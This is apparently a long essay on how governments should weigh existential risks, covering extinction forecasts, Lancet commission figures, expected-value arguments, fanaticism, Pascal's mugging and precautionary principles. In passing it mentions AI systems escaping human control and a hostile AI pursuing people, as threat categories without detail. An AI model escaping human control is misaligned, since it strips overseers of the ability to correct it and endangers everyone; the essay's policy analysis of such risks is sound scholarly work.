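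The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates. The organisers found this puzzling, since both groups had good reasons to listen and had exchanged millions of words. People who were already worried may have been more likely to become experts in these subjects. Superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, where predicting little change is usually right.

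The Institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them study the question for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

Medians also hide differences within a group. Suppose five forecasters put a risk at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Their median is 0.1%, but their average is 4.2%, which is 42 times higher and comes almost entirely from one person. Someone who thought each forecaster equally likely to be right should use the average, for the same reason that Weitzman's policymaker gave so much influence to the expert with the heavier tail, but would prefer the median if they suspected the 20% was a mistake.

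### Checking the short-run forecasts

By the middle of 2025 the Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and AI experts had given 24.6%. One of the four results was a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had thought there was a 2.3% chance of this by 2025, and experts 8.6%, but two companies announced in July of that year that their systems had achieved it.

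People who gave a low estimate of AI risk because they expected slow progress now have a reason to raise it. How much they should raise it depends on whether they think very capable systems would be dangerous, which a mathematics score does not measure. The forecasters who were most accurate on short-run questions did not give consistently higher or lower probabilities of extinction, so short-run accuracy does not show which group to believe about 2100.

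Scoring also does a poor job of distinguishing small probabilities. If AI does not cause extinction by 2100, a forecaster who said 0.38% will score only slightly better than one who said 3%. To tell them apart, we would need many independent dangers of the same kind. With 100 such dangers, the chance that none happened would be about 5% if the true risk of each was 3%, and 68% if it was 0.38%. Weather forecasters get a test like this every few months, but people forecasting human extinction never will.

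### Seventeen threats to health

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* put unprecedented and familiar dangers on a single list. Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports that the commission's 35 specialists reviewed hundreds of possible threats and chose 17. They looked for large expected harm, data to put into a model, and practical ways for governments to respond, according to Arab48's *من السمنة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). These criteria are sensible for health planning, but they can easily exclude a danger with no precedent, for lack of data, and they do exclude one that nobody knows how to prevent.

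The commission measured harm in healthy years of life lost to death, illness or disability. For each threat, it took the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario for 2025 to 2100, according to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. For climate change, the difference is about 1.89 billion years, which Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* describes as the saving from limiting warming to around 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C.

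The commission saw a potential for extinction this century in only two of the 17 threats on its list, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI. The other fifteen, including obesity, smoking and poor education, qualified because each could mean the loss of more than a billion healthy years. "Malicious use" is a loose label, since Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes a passage that includes AI systems escaping human control.

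The commission did not compare the probabilities of its threats, and the 2022 tournament had already produced forecasts of extinction. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, therefore overstates when he calls the commission's study the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of extinction this century from current data. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the forecasters who worked with the commission disagreed widely about AI, and that its AI estimates are theoretical because no malicious AI event has yet done harm on a global scale.

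CNN puts the loss from malicious AI at about 10.4 billion healthy years, close to the figures for obesity and natural pandemics. If everyone died in 2060, about ten billion people would each lose up to 40 years before 2100, or very roughly 400 billion years in total. A loss of 10.4 billion years could therefore represent a 2% or 3% chance of extinction, or a larger chance of something much less severe. A government can't tell from the total alone which of these it should prepare for, and the total leaves out every life after 2100.

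### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can use the deaths of similar people to estimate a customer's chance of dying, but they see no past cases similar enough to AI to allow this. They also see no theory of AI catastrophe comparable to the physics used to predict asteroid orbits. That leaves subjective judgement, which they describe as feelings dressed up as numbers.

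They don't think using good forecasters would make the method reliable. A forecaster might consistently overestimate the probability of very unlikely events by a factor of 100 and still score well on ordinary questions about elections and prices. Policymakers would have no way to discover the error, even though it could determine whether a costly restriction looked worthwhile.

They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a probability based on private intuition is not such a reason. They accept that governments should prepare for AI risks, but favour policies that would be useful whether the probability is high or low.

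Governments already act on judgement in other areas. The British register, for example, scores the risk of a terrorist attack, though nobody expects that score to be as firm as a flood estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that intelligence agencies can learn from real attacks and failed plots. This is a fair distinction, but one of degree, and their argument is more convincing against trusting a precise figure than against using judgement at all.

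### The estimate inside a decision

Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on the probability of the disaster, even when officials decline to estimate it. Suppose Britain could spend £138 million a year on a precaution that would remove a tenth of the annual risk of human extinction. Officials assessing road safety value preventing one death at about £2 million, so preventing the deaths of all 69 million people in Britain would be worth £138 trillion. On these figures, the precaution is worth its cost if the annual risk is above 1 in 100,000. A minister who rejects it because nobody knows the probability makes the same choice as one who is sure the risk is lower than that.

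We can't infer the minister's belief about extinction directly from the decision, because the minister might doubt that the precaution would remove a tenth of the risk, or might object to how it restricts people's freedom. The calculation is still useful because it replaces the impossible task of giving an exact probability with the easier one of judging whether the risk is above or below a threshold.

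A range of probabilities can often answer that question. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and says how confident it is. For AI, an official could start with the tournament's two medians. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year and 3% is about 1 in 2,600. Both are above 1 in 100,000, so the £138 million precaution meets that threshold whichever group is right.

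If the same precaution cost £2.8 billion, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 5,000. The spending would then be justified on the experts' figure but not on the superforecasters'. Reporting the range shows this disagreement, which an average would hide, but the official still needs another rule to decide whether to spend the money.

The range is open to dispute. These medians come from people who agreed to spend months forecasting catastrophes, and some well-informed critics would put the risk far below 1 in 100,000 a year. A range that included everyone's estimate would run from almost zero to almost certain, which is too wide to guide nearly any decision. A useful range has to exclude some views, and whoever sets it should have to explain why.

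## Small probabilities and very large stakes

Someone who thinks human extinction is very unlikely can still believe that governments should give priority to preventing it. The usual argument for this has three premises:

1. An existential catastrophe would be a far greater loss than any other disaster, because it would destroy humanity's future.
2. People can make it less likely, if only slightly.
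3. Priority should depend on the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability.

If policies are judged by multiplying the size of a loss by the reduction in its probability, even a tiny reduction outranks almost anything else a government could do when the loss is large enough. Most critics accept this calculation in ordinary cases but doubt that it leads to sensible decisions when the loss is enormous and the probability minute. Some also doubt that the loss is as large as proponents of the argument say.

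### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war was greater, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. In today's population of about 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. But survivors of the first war might rebuild, and the Earth could stay habitable for about a billion years. Civilisation has lasted only a few thousand years, so nearly all of its history might still be to come.

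People's intuitions about extinction depend on what they consider about the future. In a 2019 survey by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. This rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Someone who believes that nobody loses anything by never being born can still reject Parfit's conclusion, however good the future would be.

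In his 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each person lived for a century, there would be ten quadrillion (10^16) future lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

Bostrom concluded that people who want to do the most good, regardless of whom it benefits, should try to "maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok. Unlike maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, it takes account of how likely a catastrophe is. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb because people have other moral aims too.

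### The case for people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can justify spending much more on prevention even without counting future generations. They use the same method an agency uses to decide whether to make a road safer. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

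Suppose a policy reduced the risk of death for all 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent 340,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per death prevented, the benefit would be worth $3.4 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious calculation. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, then estimate the value to 330 million Americans of making one less likely over the next decade.

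| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American deaths prevented | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per death | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost of the programme | Under $400 billion |

The programme would include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, measures against accidental nuclear war and AI safety research. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme would be worth its cost even if the benefits to everyone else were ignored.

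The first figure in the table is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, but both numbers are their own judgement. Given the table's other figures, the programme would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, based mainly on Ord's estimates, so the programme would need to remove only about a thirtieth of the risk to break even. But if the total risk were below 0.06%, no programme could reduce it enough to justify spending $400 billion.

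Shulman and Thornley base their case for pandemic preparation on the cost of another pandemic like Covid-19, so it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. On that estimate, the country should be willing to spend up to $32 billion a year to reduce the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect their proposed measures to cost less than this and reduce the chance by at least as much. Any protection against a far worse disease would be an additional benefit.

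Shulman and Thornley also think the argument from future generations "overshoots". A government that took it literally might pay scientists not to develop slightly risky technologies, or staff underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Voters would not accept that. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the same risk reduction, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second removes only a quarter of a point.

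Refuges, where a small group could survive and later rebuild civilisation, are an exception. They would save few people alive today, so they do badly on a test that counts only benefits to those people. Shulman and Thornley would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year per American would provide $1.65 billion a year.

### A mugger without a gun

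The argument from future generations can seem to justify almost anything. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and has to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal values the money in it as much as one happy day. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 days for the price of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had named the problem in 2007.)

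Earlier in the conversation, Pascal gave the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning ten times the money, but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much. This was a good defence, because if his probability always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise would be worth the wallet. He loses because he then agrees to a single probability for every promise, whatever its size. A more careful Pascal would refuse, but he would need a reason to think his probability keeps falling that fast.

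In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger appeals to existential risk instead of magic. He tells a modern Pascal in a pub that a secret group is about to release a deadly plague, and that the brewery is also developing the vaccine but needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. Pascal puts the chance that the story is true at one in a quadrillion. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the mugger a pint would save ten lives in expectation.

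The mugger adds that every action has some chance of destroying humanity. Driving to one supermarket rather than another might cause a crash with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that he could invent an equally absurd story about the other supermarket, so the risks cancel out. Ord and colleagues gave the same reply about dropping a pencil. The mugger answers that the two risks are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and that even a tiny difference would matter more than the shopping. The mugger is right, but Pascal can act on the difference only if he has some idea which risk is greater.

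Philosophers call the view that leads Pascal into trouble fanaticism. On this view, for any good outcome you could have for certain and any probability, however small, there is some better outcome you should prefer to have with that probability. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, sees a tinge of fanaticism in another of Bostrom's 2013 calculations, which counts digital minds spread across space. Bostrom gave a 1% chance that there could be 10^52 future lives, and said that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10^20 lives. His inputs actually give 10^30. This ten-billion-fold error doesn't change his conclusion, which may be a reason to distrust decisions based on numbers of this size.

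### The devil's trades

Fanaticism is harder to reject than the mugging makes it seem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the chance of success by 0.999.

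| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

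- A timid theory sometimes lets you refuse a slightly riskier trade however much larger the reward is.
- A reckless theory tells you to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one.
- A non-transitive theory can rank each ticket above the one before without ranking the last above the first.

If every trade is worth accepting, you can go from certainty down to any probability you like in small steps, each an improvement. The final gamble must then be better than the certainty you started with, unless "better than" fails to carry over from one step to the next.

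The natural way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit. Once a reward is close to the limit, making it larger adds almost no value. But if the limit applies to the total value of all the happy lives in history, the value of saving people today depends on how close that total already is to the limit. How much we should spend on preventing pandemics would then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt.

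Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives this as one of several problems with avoiding fanaticism. Another is that you may have to refuse a gamble even though you know you would prefer it after learning more, whatever you learned. Wilkinson considers these results worse than fanaticism, and so finds fanaticism highly plausible. Harris, in *Summary*, gives the example of a donor with £1,500, who could either buy mosquito nets that would probably save a life or fund a charity that wants to simulate brains in computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely. The charity's goal is probably physically impossible, but a fanatic should choose the brain-simulation charity if the possible reward is large enough.

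Others take such results as a reason not to rely on the theory. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory is a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can sometimes ignore it without being irrational. This seems a reasonable response to the devil example, but a minister deciding about a real danger would still need to know where the tool stops working.

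### Ignoring tiny chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested the same thing in 1714, when discussing what became known as the St Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 for heads on the first flip, and doubles with each extra flip. The expected prize is infinite, because each possible number of flips adds another dollar to it. But someone who paid $1 million to play would have only a 1-in-524,288 chance of getting the money back. Monton argues that people who always maximise expected value will needlessly end up poor or close to death in situations like this.

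The cut-off is hard to set. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day. The chance of a fatal crash on any one car journey is far lower, so by that standard there would be no reason to wear a seat belt. Over a lifetime of driving, though, the risk for an American is about 1%. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off therefore depends on the length of time the analyst considers, as do the likelihood scores in the British risk register.

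Whether a chance seems small enough to ignore can also depend on how an analyst divides up the outcomes. In a lottery with a million tickets and a different valuable prize for each, a ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning any particular prize. An analyst who ignored every chance that small would value the ticket at nothing, even though it is certain to win something valuable. A usable rule for ignoring small chances would have to specify which ones to group together first.

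### Small changes to large probabilities

Many published estimates of existential risk are far higher than one in a quadrillion. Ord puts the total at 1 in 6, and even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. People who work on existential risk therefore often reply that they are not asking anyone to act on a tiny probability.

But a decision depends on how much the action changes the probability, and that change may still be tiny. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000. If the effect were proportional to spending, a $1,000 donation would reduce the risk by 1 in 400 billion.

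Tarsney argues that a small change in a sizeable probability is different from a small probability. A voter's candidate usually has a real chance of winning already, perhaps 50%, and her vote raises it very slightly. Similarly, humanity has a substantial chance of surviving and a substantial chance of not surviving, and a donation slightly raises the chance of survival. A cut-off for improbable outcomes would not apply to either outcome. It would apply only if the donor looked solely at the difference she made and ignored how the world might turn out.

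Tarsney thinks that people who dislike fanaticism will dislike it just as much in this form, and that any rule that forbids it in every case conflicts with very plausible principles of rational choice. He suggests that they instead treat some of these choices as having no required answer. A donor could then support either cause, though this view would not help her choose between them.

The problem is less severe for governments because they can act on a large scale. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, their programme would save an expected five million lives worldwide at about $80,000 each, which is well worth it for a government that values a life at $7 million or more. But the donor in Harris's example can probably save a life for £1,500 with mosquito nets, so she has to count future generations to prefer reducing existential risk, unless she finds a project far better than the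 programme's average.

### If the danger continues

Counting future generations multiplies the stakes only if they are likely to exist. Thorstad, who thinks Ord's estimates are too high, argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a high risk of extinction can make preventing it less valuable than it seems, because people who survive this century will still face the risks of later centuries.

In the simplest version of his model, every century has the same risk r and every century that humanity survives has the same value. The expected number of centuries survived, including this one, is then

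(1 − r) / r

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 1 in 6 every century, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is five. Eliminating all of this century's risk, but none of the risk later, would raise that number to six. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 every century, the same change would raise the number from 999 to 1,000. In both cases, making this century completely safe adds one expected century, and removing a tenth of this century's risk adds a tenth of a century.

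The result changes greatly if later centuries are safer. Here the risk in this century is 1 in 6.

| Risk in each later century | Expected gain from removing all of this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1 century |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 170 centuries |
| 1 in a million | About 170,000 centuries |
| Zero for a billion years | About 1.7 million centuries |

In Balfour's dialogue, Pascal raises a similar objection, that humanity will probably go extinct later anyway. He puts the chance at 99%, which reduces the mugger's offer to a tenth of a life for £2. Thorstad's version is much more damaging, because moving from the bottom row of the table to the top divides the gain by more than a million.

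Ord and others think that the present is unusually dangerous, and that humanity could become much safer if it gets through the next few centuries. It might become wiser, or settle other planets so that a single disaster could not reach everyone. Thorstad doubts that either would make humanity safe enough. Settlements on Mars, for example, would not protect people from a hostile AI system that could follow them there. Nobody has good evidence about risks that far ahead. But the long-term benefit can be large without perfect safety soon if the annual risk keeps falling steadily, as in the earlier example of a 0.1% risk.

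In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad adds that calculations like Bostrom's often assume a change in the total risk over the whole future. If each century had a 1-in-1,000 risk, humanity's chance of surviving for a billion years would be so close to zero that nothing done in this century alone could raise it by even a millionth of a percentage point. Thorstad also objects to estimates that assume a population close to the largest the environment could support, since people may choose to have fewer children.

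None of these objections affects the value of saving people alive today. The objections make Shulman and Thornley's argument more important, because it does not depend on what happens in later centuries.

### Value beyond survival

MacAskill accepts that the long-term future matters enormously but disputes that this makes survival the overriding priority. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, he argues that humanity could survive and still achieve only a small part of what it might have. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that the future would then be a tenth as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value from 8% of the best possible future to 10%. Making the future twice as good, with the chance of survival still at 80%, would raise it to 16%.

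MacAskill and Assadi (2026) use this idea against Bostrom's rule in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*. They say the rule assumes that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible, so that avoiding catastrophe is all that matters. In their example, governments could create a world government that would reduce extinction risk from 1% to zero, but also lock in authoritarian control and make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. Bostrom's rule favours the world government, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Yet it would lower the expected value of the future from 99% of its potential to 95%.

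The 5% is invented, and the equivalent figure for a real policy would be very hard to estimate. We know what it would take for everyone to die, but people disagree about what makes a society good, and a decision made now might not bind anyone for long. Bostrom could also reply that a rule of thumb need not work in every case. The example still shows that maximising the chance of survival can conflict with maximising expected value, even though Bostrom used expected value to argue for the rule.

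### Big bang, low bar

It takes less confidence to investigate a danger than to make large sacrifices to prevent it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, proposes that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less evidence we should need before taking it seriously. He compares this to how ordinary institutions treat one kind of mistake as worse than another. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

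Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Six months earlier, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned managers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets, that rubber seals called O-rings could fail catastrophically. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", and the company then overruled its engineers.

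NASA's management said it aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per shuttle flight, but NASA engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was more like 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended with the loss of the shuttle, so the engineers' estimate was much closer. Price thinks NASA should have demanded strong evidence that the seals would hold, rather than making the engineers prove that the seals would fail.

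Price applies the same standard to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Leading AI researchers were divided over the concern. Because wrongly dismissing the danger could lead to eight billion deaths, Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who dismiss it. As a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk, he suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

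The comparison has limits, some of which Price points out. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part that worried them and could point to seals damaged on earlier flights. NASA also had a procedure for hearing their warning and could have waited for a warmer day. AI had no comparable institution when Price was writing.

Price doesn't say exactly how far the probability threshold should fall as the stakes rise. A 1-in-100 risk of seven deaths amounts to 0.07 expected deaths. A risk of killing all eight billion people gives the same figure at a probability of about 1 in 110 billion. A threshold that low would admit many far-fetched stories, though not the mugger's in Balfour's pub. Price accepts that his principle could seem to prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster is large enough. He answers that we have to rely on the judgement of the experts who raise the concern, and that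 the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. That answer excludes the mugger, but people must still decide who counts as an expert on a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Investigating a risk often takes few resources, as it did for the asteroid YR4 and for the fear of igniting the atmosphere. A low threshold for investigating is harder to defend when the investigation is itself dangerous, as it can be when virologists modify a pathogen to find out whether it could cause a pandemic.

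## Decision rules that look to the worst case

A government that can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe could ignore probability and plan for the worst. Critics often accuse existential-risk researchers of recommending this, but "planning for the worst" has three different meanings. The earlier example of the town below a dam can illustrate all three. The dam has a 1-in-10,000 chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse would cost £10 billion.

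- The town's planners could weigh the worst case by its probability. They would then spend up to £1 million a year, the expected loss from the dam, to remove the danger.
- They could choose by the worst case alone. They would then move the town to higher ground even if this cost £9 billion, because losing £9 billion is better than losing £10 billion.
- They could study the worst case to find weaknesses. They might notice that a collapse would flood both the hospital and the emergency control room, and move the control room.

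Most existential-risk researchers argue for studying the worst case and giving it weight in decisions, but not for deciding by it alone. Cremer and Kemp, who criticise the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021), say its dominant approach often treats the option with the highest expected value as the best choice. Taleb and colleagues come closer to deciding by the worst case, because they would not accept any real chance of global ruin, whatever the benefit.

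In his 2013 paper, Bostrom rejected maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. We can't completely eliminate the risk of extinction, because something like vacuum decay could happen at any moment, so every option has extinction as its worst case. Following maximin would therefore mean doing whatever would be best if the world were about to end, which Bostrom suggests would be to throw a party.

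### When nobody agrees on the odds

Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. An older and narrower idea, Knightian uncertainty, comes from the economist Frank Knight, who argued in 1921 that people sometimes know what might happen but can't give it any probability.

The Harvard law professor Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes pure Knightian uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, where people know only the range a figure lies in. A range is often enough to make a decision. If a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. But the climate scientist Curry (2019) points out that this approach requires credible upper and lower limits, including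 for the worst case. Without them, analysts can still judge that some events are possible and others are not.

One old suggestion is to treat all outcomes as equally likely. The probabilities then depend on how the analyst lists the outcomes. If the list is "extinction" and "survival", extinction gets a probability of 50%. If the analyst divides survival into prosperity, stagnation, and collapse followed by recovery, the probability of extinction falls to 25%, even though there is no new evidence.

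Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they believe in. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, yet the dogs would still face uncertainty. He accepts that it is rare to know nothing about the probabilities. Regulators can usually give a range, such as "above 1% but below 5%", which weakens the case for ignoring probability altogether.

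### Maximin in two payoff tables

Whether maximin, the rule of picking the least bad worst outcome, is sensible depends on the payoffs. Sunstein takes this example from a 2006 paper by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner:

| Choice | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | You receive $100 | Someone shoots you |
| B | You receive $50 | You get a slap on the wrist |

Under maximin, you choose B, which is sensible if you know nothing about the odds. Suppose you value your life at $10 million. The extra $50 from A is worth the risk only if the chance of being shot is below about 1 in 200,000, and you have no reason to believe it is.

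In an example of Sunstein's own, a government has to decide whether to allow a new technology.

| Choice | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it | Gain of $2 billion a year | Loss of $10 million a year |
| Ban it | No change | No change |

Maximin recommends the ban because a ban leaves things unchanged, which is better than a small loss. If the chance of the loss were 1 in 100,000, the government would give up almost $2 billion a year to avoid an expected loss of $100. Even without knowing the odds, officials could calculate that a ban has the higher expected value only if the chance of the loss is above 99.5%.

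Officials can often tell whether maximin is reasonable by looking at the payoffs. Sunstein suggests they ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. This is a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. It works only if people can say how much worse one outcome is than another, which is difficult when one of them is the end of humanity.

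Economists have objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection misses the point because it assumes that the chooser has probabilities to work with. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. One, which it calls ambiguity aversion, means assuming unfavourable probabilities when you can't assign sharp ones. The other, risk avoidance, means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when you know the odds. Someone can accept either reason without following maximin, which gives all the weight to the worst outcome.

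### Precautionary principles

Governments have put some of this thinking into international agreements. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts this with a statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin. The Wingspread statement goes further than ruling out an excuse for delay, because it calls for precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect.

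Neither says how much to sacrifice for a precaution. Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which maximin is the right guide, using three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options they reject have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

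Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, reports that all scholars working on the subject seem to agree. The requirement excludes Pascal's mugger, but it is hard to reconcile with the absence of reliable probabilities because, as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability to be very low.

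Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees, arguing that a country that followed maximin would spend so much on cutting emissions that higher energy prices would probably cause significant unemployment and poverty. This disagreement exposes a weakness in the principle, which under Gardiner's conditions applies only when people care little about what they give up. In those cases, almost everyone would agree to the precaution anyway. The principle therefore doesn't help governments where they most need it, in disputes over precautions that require people to give up things they care a lot about.

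Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposed that governments should guard against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible. His first two reasons are that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and that politicians may put off precautions with immediate costs and distant benefits. Only his third reason, the distinction between risk and uncertainty, points towards maximin. Most of his case is therefore for giving catastrophes their proper weight, which existential-risk researchers also recommend.

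*There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured our intuitions about precaution in a single rule. It looks instead to a variety of practices used in navigation. A captain in fog, for example, can slow down, post a lookout and keep away from rocks without first choosing a decision rule.

### A catastrophe on either side

Precaution is much harder when a technology reduces one danger but creates another. In solar geoengineering, for example, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which might prevent catastrophic warming. But the particles could disrupt the rains that billions of people depend on for food, and if the spraying suddenly stopped, much of the warming it had held back would return within a decade or two.

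Gardiner's principle doesn't settle whether to use geoengineering. Nobody has reliable probabilities, and both using it and rejecting it could lead to an unacceptable outcome. But the benefit of using it is protection from a catastrophe, so nobody could say they care little about losing that protection. People might think the principle forbids geoengineering if they consider only the side effects, or requires it if they consider only the warming.

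Sunstein's 2006 principle also calls for precautions in both directions, but its concern with expected value gives officials a way to compare them. Suppose the chance of catastrophic warming is 1%, and geoengineering would halve it. Geoengineering would then reduce the total risk if it added less than half a percentage point of new danger. If experts can say only that the new danger is between 0.1% and 2%, the total could fall to 0.6% or rise to 2.5%, so officials can't tell from the calculation whether geoengineering would reduce the risk.

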